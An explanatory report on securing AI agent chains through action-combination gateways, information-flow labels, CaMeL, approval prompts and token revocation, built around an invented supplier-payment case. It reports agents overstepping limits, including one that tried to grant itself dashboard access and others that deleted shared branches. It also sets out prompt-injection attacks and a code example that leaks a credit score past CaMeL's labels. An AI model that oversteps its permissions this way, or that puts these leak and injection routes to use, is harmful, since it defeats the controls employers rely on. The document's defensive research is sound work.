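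The ban also blocks the email Dana asked for. The gateway compares only action types, so it cannot distinguish a message containing just the arrival date from one containing the credit score. Muruaga allows exceptions through an intent specification, a list of the task's resources and actions that the person starting the session fixes in advance. If the specification explicitly permits both types in a forbidden pair, the gateway lifts the ban on that pair. This would let Dana's email through, but it would also let through an email that leaks the credit score.

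The payment hardly requires the report, so the agent could avoid the conflict by not buying it. Zhou and Zhang propose building this choice into planning by having the agent look for a plan that does the job well enough and requires only permissions within its current authority.

Checking for forbidden pairs also misses some indirect routes. An agent might read a confidential file, write its contents to another document and send that document to a colleague, and no two of those steps would form a forbidden pair. Muruaga therefore also forbids certain ordered sequences of three or more action types. The gateway refuses any call that would complete such a sequence, even if unrelated actions came in between.

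### Budgets for a whole session

Repeating one permitted action can also produce a forbidden result, as with the three bank connectors that could each pay Harlow's invoice in full. Muruaga limits six things in a session: the number of hand-overs, total possible harm (the "blast radius"), irreversible actions, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost.

For possible harm, each resource gets a score from 0 to 1. With the default weights, this is

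score = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

Muruaga rates sending an external email at 0.7, 1.0 and 0.5 on these factors, which gives 0.78. Suppose Dana's agent has a ceiling of 2.0 and each email uses up 0.78. It can send two emails, but a third would bring the total to 2.34. By default, each hand-over lowers the ceiling to 70% of the previous one, so the payments sub-agent has a ceiling of 1.4. It also inherits the amount already used. If Dana's agent has sent one email, the sub-agent has 0.62 left and can't send any.

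None of the six ceilings is an amount of money, so the employer would need to add one to limit total payments. The connectors would also have to share a single count. Zhou and Zhang describe two agents that each have permission to buy one item for a task that needs only one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, they propose that an agent reserve part of the shared limit before acting. Checking what remains and reserving it must be one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the last item.

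### What the two theorems prove

Muruaga's first theorem concerns how much an attacker gains by taking over a sub-agent. Let Hᵢ be the resources that agent i may use and whose harm scores fit within its remaining budget. Then

Hᵢ ⊆ Hᵢ₋₁.

A sub-agent can therefore reach only what the agent above it could reach. The proof assumes that every hand-over narrows the scope, that each agent inherits the budget already used, and that the same harm scores apply to every agent. The sub-agent may still be able to reach everything the agent above it could, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that risk shrinks. The theorem also covers only a single line of agents and does not by itself limit the total across parallel branches.

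The other theorem, composition soundness, is that no sequence of actions that passes the gateway can produce a forbidden outcome. The theorem assumes that every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types, and that X contains such a pair for each outcome. The proof is that both types in the pair would have to occur, but once one is in the history, the gateway refuses a call of the other type.

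This theorem requires X to stay fixed during the session and the gateway to decide on calls one at a time. If the gateway decided on calls simultaneously, two sub-agents could start the two halves of a forbidden pair at the same moment, and neither call would be in the history when the gateway checked the other. The theorem proves only that the gateway enforces the list X, without showing that the list is right. It assumes that X is complete, which is the hardest condition to meet.

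### How well the combination rules worked

Muruaga designed and ran the 3,154 test instances, some of which were drawn from the same benchmark tasks. The central test used 609 combinations of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the test program inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate call. This tests the gateway without relying on the model to resist the attack. The tests on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, and on Agent Security Bench used prepared histories with no live model.

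| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the gateway | With it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, theft of data or money | 75–100%, depending on the category | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destructive actions | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench (400 cases) | 100% | 15.0% |

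The combination rules provided most of the protection against theft. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came from checking actions against the intent specification. Many direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent need only one permitted action, so the combination rules don't apply to them.

The method doesn't examine the arguments of individual calls, so it would allow a transfer to a thief's account if paying suppliers were part of the task. It relies on other checks to catch the wrong account number.

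Muruaga ran 949 AgentDojo combinations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each, to measure how the gateway affected useful work. The share of completed user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person granting those approvals. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% with the refusals and to 58.8% with the simulated approvals. Authorisation took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of calls on an otherwise idle computer, excluding network and model time.

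These results are encouraging, but the attacks came from published benchmarks, and Muruaga wrote separate rules for each set of tasks. The rules were also corrected after preliminary checks, before the final runs. On AgentDojo, Progent with hand-written rules also stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks. Progent mostly checks calls one at a time, so AgentDojo may not be a demanding test of rules about combinations of calls.

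### The list has to be complete

Nine action types give 36 possible pairs and 504 ordered sequences of three different types. Forbidding them all would stop most work, so someone has to choose which to forbid. Muruaga's procedure starts with the outcomes to prevent and works back to the actions that produce them. Each set of benchmark tasks required forbidding only three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences. The number of forbidden combinations depends on how many outcomes the company wants to prevent, not how many tools it has.

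But a missing rule can let attacks succeed. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the InjecAgent rules, successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. In the AgentDojo test, four of the 18 successful attacks deleted files because the rules did not forbid deleting after reading. The other 14 used an action type that the user's own task also needed.

The rules also depend on how tools are classified. In Agent Security Bench, two tools that sent data outside counted as "write" tools, so the ban on reading data and then sending it outside did not apply to them. Those two tools accounted for all 60 attacks that still succeeded in that test.

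### Following the data

A more precise remedy, called information-flow control, is to label each piece of data and keep the label attached as the agent uses the data. A confidentiality label specifies who may receive the data, and an integrity label specifies how far to trust it. *SPA* (2026) traces both kinds of label to older security models. Sensitive data should not reach unauthorised recipients, and untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need reliable input.

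When software combines two pieces of data, the result has to satisfy both labels. Let Q be the permitted readers and t the level of trust. The rule in *APPA* (2026) is then

(Q₁, t₁) ∧ (Q₂, t₂) = (Q₁ ∩ Q₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

Only people who may read both inputs may read the result, and the result is no more trustworthy than the weaker input. Suitable labels for the Harlow chain might be:

| Data | Permitted readers | Trust |
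|---|---|---|
| Arrival date from the bank | Employer, Harlow | High |
| Credit score from the data provider | Employer | High |
| Account number from the emailed invoice | Employer, Harlow | Low |
| Message with the date only | Employer, Harlow | High |
| Message with the date and score | Employer | High |

A rule that Harlow must be among the permitted readers allows the message with the date and blocks the one with the score. Forbidding the pair of actions would block both. A rule that payments need a highly trusted account number would also catch the forged invoice from the previous section. These rules depend on correct starting labels. If nobody tells the system that credit reports are for the employer only, it treats the score as ordinary text and allows the message.

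### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Labels are hard to track through a language model because anything in the model's context may influence its output. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) limits this problem by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which would handle Dana's request as follows.

1. A planning model reads her sentence and the tool descriptions, but no emails, invoices or reports. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that contains the tool calls.
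2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results in variables. The planning model does not see their contents.
3. If the program needs a fact from free text, such as the amount on the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
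5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

A simplified plan might include these lines:

```
report  = get_credit_report("Harlow")
payment = pay(invoice)
message = "Your money will arrive on " + payment.date
send_email(harlow_address, message)
```

The program buys the report, but the message doesn't depend on it, so the email can go out. If the plan had used the quarantined model to write a message from both `payment` and `report`, the message would have inherited the report's restrictions, and the policy would have blocked sending it to Harlow.

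The division also blocks many prompt injections without label checks. An instruction in Harlow's invoice can change the value the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a tool call to a program the planning model has already written.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Two later comparisons found that, with its policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks than the alternatives. Both comparisons come from researchers with a competing system. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

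In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each. Comparing runs with the label policies on and off separates the policies' effect from that of the two-model design.

| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

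With so few tasks, the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. Across both models, attacks succeeded in five of the 622 finished runs with the policies off, and in none of the 588 with them on. On these figures, the policies reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented few attacks. Garby and colleagues explain that so few attacks succeeded because, in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would not appear in the plan for the user's task. The figures may understate the policies' value to Dana's employer, because the benchmark measures planted instructions and not honest mistakes like the email about the credit score.

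Some tasks fail because they require what the policies forbid. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the payment must depend on untrusted text. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can make explicit exceptions, called endorsements, to let chosen untrusted data influence a protected action. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 attempts. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, an attacker had replaced the payment instructions in a file. Dana's forged invoice is the same kind of case. Once the plan endorses the invoice's account number, the labels no longer protect the payment.

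CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, than an agent with no defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested both on AgentDojo with gpt-4o and found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL.

### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL's protection applies to a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

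The database agent and the main agent both treated the instruction as untrusted data. But the main agent put the resulting summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the entire request as its user's words. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added the outside email to its program. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the untrusted label was lost when the main agent passed the summary on.

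The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and the recipient's planning model receives only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The constructed attack proves that the gap exists, but the benchmark's attacks seem to exploit it rarely, since CaMeL in each agent was enough to stop nearly all of them. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without data policies, so these figures do not measure protection against leaks like that of the credit score.

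### Checking the plan before it runs

A refusal at step 7 comes late, after the employer has bought the report and paid Harlow. Because CaMeL writes its program in advance, Nikolaou and colleagues can check the plan before any tool runs. Their system turns the program into a map of its possible paths and tests rules that cover the whole run. A rule for the credit report could be

AG(email_to_supplier ⇒ ¬body_uses_credit_report).

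AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires that no email to a supplier ever uses text from the report. If a plan could break the rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, which the planning model can use to repair the program. The same method can require something to happen eventually, such as closing an incident ticket, which a check on one call cannot easily do.

The map simplifies loops, so the checker may reject a safe plan. Some facts, including the exact readers of a value, are known only while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore keep CaMeL's checks on individual calls.

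### Labels that spread too far

Labels accumulate restrictions as an agent works. Suppose Dana's agent uses the ordinary loop, in which one model sees everything, and a system gives its whole context a single label. After step 4, that label becomes "employer only". Every later message inherits the label, so the system refuses the email at step 7 even if the email contains only the date. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that a context label can quickly become too restrictive. CaMeL delays the problem by dividing work between models, which keeps restricted data away from the planning model.

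Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread between agents. The simulation used random tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, without language models or working tools. It counted the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had received some. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because messages did not pass through agents that didn't need them. In five-agent systems where four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, sending messages through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over the best possible layout.

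Using more agents also reduced the spread because each had a separate context, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents helped too. Dana's employer could have a separate agent handle credit reports and return only "pay" or "hold" to the main one. But no layout removed the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

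Even the answer "hold" reveals something about the credit report, so someone has to approve its release from the restricted agent. Relaxing a confidentiality label in this way is called declassification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes graded labels that estimate how much a result reveals about the original data. A single word could then be less restricted than a summary. Someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable, and the estimate may be wrong.

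### Small leaks across sessions

A series of small disclosures can reveal as much as a large one. If Harlow's score is a whole number from 0 to 100, it has 101 possible values. The answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can rule out about half the remaining values, so seven answers are enough to identify the score (2⁷ = 128). An employer that lets single yes-or-no answers leave the company could therefore disclose the whole score over seven sessions.

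Garby and colleagues found ways to get such answers past CaMeL's labels. In this adapted example, the text of the email contains nothing from the report:

```
low  = True
good = True
if report.score > 50:  low = False
if low:                good = False
if good:               send_email(harlow_address, "Thank you!")
```

If the score is 80, the program sets `low` to False and labels it, then skips the next line, so `good` stays True and unrestricted. Harlow receives the email only if the score is above 50. A plan for Dana's payment is unlikely to contain this code by accident, but the code shows that CaMeL's tracking has gaps. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the part that tracks labels. Each attempt can reveal another yes-or-no answer through whether a policy blocked it, so a program that keeps retrying can collect many answers.

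To rule out gaps like these, Garby and colleagues define a small programming language and give machine-checked proofs about it. If a program makes no exceptions, changing the protected data cannot change the outputs that an unauthorised observer sees, apart from whether the program finishes. The guarantee applies only to data and tools inside the language.

A simpler gap in the rules on combinations is that their history ends with the session. Dana's agent could buy the credit report on Monday and save a summary in her notes. In a new session on Tuesday, it could read the notes and email the summary to Harlow, with no record that the text came from a licensed report. Muruaga tested an attack that splits reading and sending between sessions, and the gateway let it through, as expected from the design. Labels would stop this attack only if the notes kept them.

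Zhou and Zhang describe GAAP, a system that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. For Dana's employer, the history would have to include disclosures from every agent that writes to Harlow, because Harlow can combine what it learns from all of them.

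## When should a person be asked again?

A program can settle most authority checks by itself, but the system asks a person when the rules require an approval that nobody has given or when the agent has guessed something that only Dana knows. Meanwhile, the enforcement point holds the call.

Every question takes someone's time and attention, so Dana's employer has to decide which steps justify one.

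### Four reasons to interrupt

The case for asking again is stronger when the action cannot be reversed, its effects are large, the recipient is new, or the user's meaning is unclear. Software practitioners gave similar reasons in interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They considered an action's scope and risk, whether it matched what they wanted, and whether they could undo it.

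A rough calculation combines the four reasons. Let p be the probability that a step is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, q the chance that the person notices the error, and c the cost of asking. A question is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c.

Large or irreversible effects raise the possible loss, L, while a new recipient or a vague instruction raises the chance of error, p. If a question takes 15 seconds of a manager's time at 40 euros an hour, it costs 17 cents. If one transfer in 1,000 is wrong and the manager would notice half of the errors, asking about the 18,400-euro transfer saves 9.20 euros on average. Asking about a 30-euro credit report that has a 1% chance of being a mistake saves an average of 15 cents, slightly less than the question costs. These values are invented, and the formula leaves out how each question affects q, the chance that the manager notices an error, in later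 questions.

When a user's meaning is unclear, an agent may have good reason to ask, even if it is trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a piece of software. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews risky actions in the user's place, should block both actions.

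Applied to the Harlow chain, the four reasons give this result:

| Step | Ask a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the mailbox | No | The agent only reads Dana's own mail |
| 2. Read the invoice | Ask Dana if several invoices are open | A wrong guess would misdirect every later step |
| 3. Query the purchase orders | No | The agent only reads, within the employer's access rules |
| 4. Buy the credit report | Ask the budget holder, unless a spending rule covers it | The purchase costs money and reveals the employer's interest in Harlow |
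| 5. Transfer 18,400 euros | Ask the finance manager | The amount is large, above Dana's limit and hard to recover |
| 6. Update the ledger and forecast | No | Both follow from the payment, and staff can correct them |
| 7. Email Harlow | Ask Dana if the address is new or the text contains more than the date | She requested this message, but nobody can take it back |

Normally, with one open invoice and a rule for small purchases, a person needs to be asked only once in the whole chain. If the account number differs from the one on record, the payment should wait, even with the manager's approval, until someone has confirmed the new number with Harlow.

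The timing of a question matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checks at intermediate points, which a mathematical model selected to save time. The 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. This supports asking Dana about the invoice at step 2. However, the model counts only time, and a check at the end can't stop a payment that has already left the bank. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

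### An approval for one action

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an agent whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent tried to change the permissions itself.

Vuppala illustrates a safer design with an invented employee, Emily, who asks for view access to a dashboard about a customer called Acme. The system identifies her account and the dashboard, checks that she may request access, and shows her exactly what the agent will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for view access.

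The request system compares the submission with this record and accepts it once. The authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. If the reply gets lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number without creating a second request. The person must confirm again if the dashboard or level of access changes.

Emily then tells the agent that the owner is out and asks it to give her access directly. The agent tries, but the application rejects the change because only a separate service can change permissions, and that service needs a decision from the designated approver. Emily's confirmation could authorize the agent to request access but not to grant it. Likewise, Dana's confirmation can't authorize a payment above her limit.

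Asking a person again doesn't help if the agent can approve the request itself. For riskier actions, Biometric Update recommends requiring a form of approval the agent cannot produce, such as a biometric check or a passkey (a login key that a person unlocks on their own device).

EU payment law already binds some approvals to their contents. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the rules for payment providers, covers payments that require at least two independent proofs of identity. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. A code for 18,400 euros to Harlow would not work for another amount or payee. The European Banking Authority notes that the rules leave the technical method open. Some automated company payments may be exempt, but Dana's employer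 could still use the same idea:

```
approved by:  finance manager, by passkey
agent:        payments-subagent
action:       one bank transfer
payee:        Harlow, account ending in 2046
amount:       €18,400.00
reference:    order 5512
expires:      10:15
uses:         1
```

The enforcement point compares every field with the held call and marks the approval as used when it releases the payment. If the bank's reply gets lost, the software has to retry with the same reference, and the bank has to recognise it. (The next section covers approvals that events overtake.)

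One approval can also cover several payments. The rule quoted in the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* allows a single code for a batch, provided the code is specific to the total amount and the payees. The manager could approve payments to Harlow, Brandt and Osei together without giving the agent general permission to pay suppliers.

### Asking on another device

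The finance manager may not be near Dana's computer. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a way to ask for consent on a separate device. OpenID Connect is a login standard based on OAuth. The flow, known as CIBA, could work as follows for the Harlow payment.

1. The payments software tells the authorisation server whom to ask and what permission it needs. It can include a short text called a binding message.
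2. The server returns a request number and sends a notification to the manager's phone.
3. The manager reads the request, proves her identity on the phone, and approves or refuses.
4. The software uses the request number to ask for the result. If the manager has approved, the server issues a token for the payment.

The agent can't approve the request as long as it has no control over the phone. The remaining risk is that the manager approves the wrong thing. Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* explains that both devices display the binding message so the user can see that the devices belong to the same transaction. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires a readable message in its February profile. But a discussion in the OpenID Foundation's *CIBA* working-group records notes that when two requests look alike, the user must compare them carefully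 to avoid approving the wrong one. The discussion suggests transferring the message by QR code where that risk is too high.

The manager also has no first screen to compare, because Dana started the request. The manager's phone must therefore display the payee, account and amount. The enforcement point should take these details from the held call, since a summary by the agent might describe a different payment.

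### What people notice

Someone who answers 40 prompts at 15 seconds each spends ten minutes on them. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the coding request at the 99th percentile had 113 tool calls, and approving every call at that pace would take 28 minutes.

Users of coding agents accept nearly all approval prompts. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they engage with some questions, although they may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

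Tests with planted errors provide better evidence. For the same post, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support a change in its product.

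The information shown in a prompt makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, an external auditor may receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from raw invoice rows. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a plain prompt gives no sign of the violation.

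| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The gain from stating the consequence is less certain, since each group had only 20 people and the estimate is compatible with no improvement. Better prompts also take longer. At the median time for the last design, answering 40 prompts would take about 22 minutes.

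People overlook problems in an agent's work as well as in its prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. Of those shown a static notice about possible errors, 8.6% noticed anything questionable, compared with 25.0% of those who got alerts that interrupted them. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more because it had displayed warnings. The interrupting alerts helped most where checking was easy. They raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in a search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. A prompt about Harlow's account should therefore show the number on the invoice beside the number on record, so that the manager can easily compare them.

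A reviewer's confidence is a poor sign of careful review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks could not reveal them.

### Is approval of every act the only real consent?

Some people hold that a user consents to an agent's consequential action only by approving that specific action. In their view, a user who wrote a rule last month could not have decided on a payment that nobody had yet proposed. Others hold that frequent prompts train people to agree, so limits set beforehand protect them better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks more often can be less safe, because a tired reviewer may approve the one harmful request among hundreds. The paper bases this on models of reviewers tested on scored data and includes no human study.

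*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the two positions more directly. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. Another answered only the questions that a reviewing model passed to them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

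| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than asking for approval of every action did. This counts against the claim that limits set beforehand protect better, at least when ordinary users write them in four broad categories. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions in those prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group asked about every action. Yan could not determine why the rates differed.

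Firm rules did better, blocking 31 (67%) of the 46 unrequested actions they settled in advance. But the people who chose firm rules may have been more cautious, and "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

The results give the other side little support either. Even the group that approved every action let about 40% of the unrequested ones through, in a session too short to test long-term fatigue. Anthropic's testers did much worse. Their results favour an automatic reviewer over a tired human one, but that reviewer judges each command when it arises, so the study doesn't test limits set beforehand. Users' own limits can be very loose. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

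Asking a person to approve every action secures their consent only if they understand what they are approving. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers with a plain prompt approved more than half of the violations, and it is hard to call those approvals informed consent. Surapani and colleagues propose that every consequential action should trace back to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. This standard doesn't require a person to approve each action. A narrow rule can meet it for a small purchase, but can't replace the finance manager's decision on a payment that company policy reserves for her.

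The evidence favours fixed limits for routine steps and a few detailed questions for the rest. Even Anthropic, which argues for fewer prompts, recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. Yan suggests two ways to reduce prompts further. After repeated approvals, a system could propose a narrow rule for one recipient and ask the user to confirm it. It could also give the user a short countdown to cancel a reversible action.

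Rare errors are still hard for any reviewer to catch. Half of the proposals in Hossain and colleagues' study were violations, but Dana's finance manager might approve hundreds of correct payments before she sees a false one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. The employer could do this with a false invoice, as long as the enforcement point would block the payment even if the manager approved it.

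## What if permissions or facts change while the chain runs?

A finance manager who approves the Harlow payment relies on what is true at that moment. Before the money leaves, someone's permission may end or a record may change. Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file with a certain name, then opens the file by that name. If the user makes the name point to a different file between those two steps, the program writes to a file the user had no right to change.

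Suppose Dana moves to another department right after step 3 and loses the right to request payments. The payments sub-agent has a token issued a few minutes earlier that still names her. If the gateway checks only the token, it releases the transfer.

Facts can change in the same way, and the longest gap in the chain may well be the wait for a person's approval. Suppose the gateway compares the account number with Harlow's record at 10:02, finds a match and holds the call for the manager. At 10:05 staff record that Harlow has closed the account. The manager approves the call at 10:10, and the payment goes to the closed account unless the gateway repeats the comparison.

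Surapani and colleagues use "authorization decay" to mean the loss of valid permission over time. Putting an expiry date on a token only partly prevents this. The token can outlast its task, so a call that was proper as the first step may be improper as the fiftieth. It can also expire midway through the task, and the system may renew it without considering what it was for.

### Tests with language-model agents

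Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this gap between an agent's tool calls. They kept the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that were suitable and needed at least two calls. They manually labelled 56 of these as vulnerable because one call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed.

Researchers used GPT-4o to test three defences against changes that occur between a check and the action that relies on it. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage plans with this weakness reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent produced. Combining two calls into one operation worked much better. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, mainly because the model no longer had to run between them.

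With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand count of 55 out of 66 tasks. It may include only the tasks the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66.

Web pages can also change while an agent is deciding what to click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 10 open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one test, the agent is allowed to buy a ticket for at most $600, but the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent reads it. All 10 agents failed every test in which a value changed or a time limit expired. Three agents resisted layout changes, such as a pop-up covering the intended button.

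The proposed defence records changes to the page while the model is choosing an action and cancels the action if it finds any. Jiang and colleagues tested it on one agent, running each of the 14 cases 10 times. Failures fell from 100% of cases to none, while a warning in the prompt made no difference. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds per action and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with the roughly 10 seconds the model took to choose an action. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent.

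To close the remaining gap, they suggest that an agent submit an action with a condition that the browser checks as it carries out the action. Dana's employer could similarly make a payment order valid only while Harlow's record and Dana's permission are unchanged. The bank can't see either one, so the gateway would have to check both just before releasing the order. Either could still change in the short time the order takes to reach the bank.

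There is still little research on this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, lists only these two studies in its category for the gap. Both concern changing facts, and neither tests what happens when a user loses a permission during a task.

### How a withdrawal reaches a running chain

After Dana loses her payment right, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time of her agent's token will keep accepting it until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes withdrawing a token as extremely hard or even impossible when the recipient checks everything offline.

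The maximum number of calls that can still succeed is

N = r × (T + d),

where r is the number of calls per minute, T is the token's life and d is the delay before the withdrawal takes effect at the issuer. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest this as a budget for out-of-date authority. Suppose d is zero and an agent makes 10 calls a minute. A 60-minute token withdrawn just after issue can serve 600 more calls, and a 5-minute token 50. If withdrawals come at random moments, the average is half as many. A delay of 30 seconds adds up to five calls, because the issuer may renew a token before it learns of the change.

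Shortening token lifetimes is one option. A service can also check the token with the issuer at every call, or the issuer can notify services when it withdraws a token. Each method has different drawbacks.

| Method | Calls that may still succeed at 10 a minute | Extra work | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 600 | One renewal an hour | The chain can run for up to an hour |
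| 5-minute token | 50 | 12 renewals an hour | The chain can run for up to five minutes |
| Notice that arrives within 6 seconds | About 1 | A connection to each service and a list of withdrawn tokens | Tokens work until they expire |
| Query at every call | Only a call already past the check | One exchange with the issuer per call | Every call stops, or goes ahead unchecked |

If a query takes 50 milliseconds, an agent making 10 calls a minute spends half a second per minute on queries, which is little compared with the time its model takes to run. Dependence on the issuer is probably the bigger problem, since an outage of one login server could stop every agent in the company.

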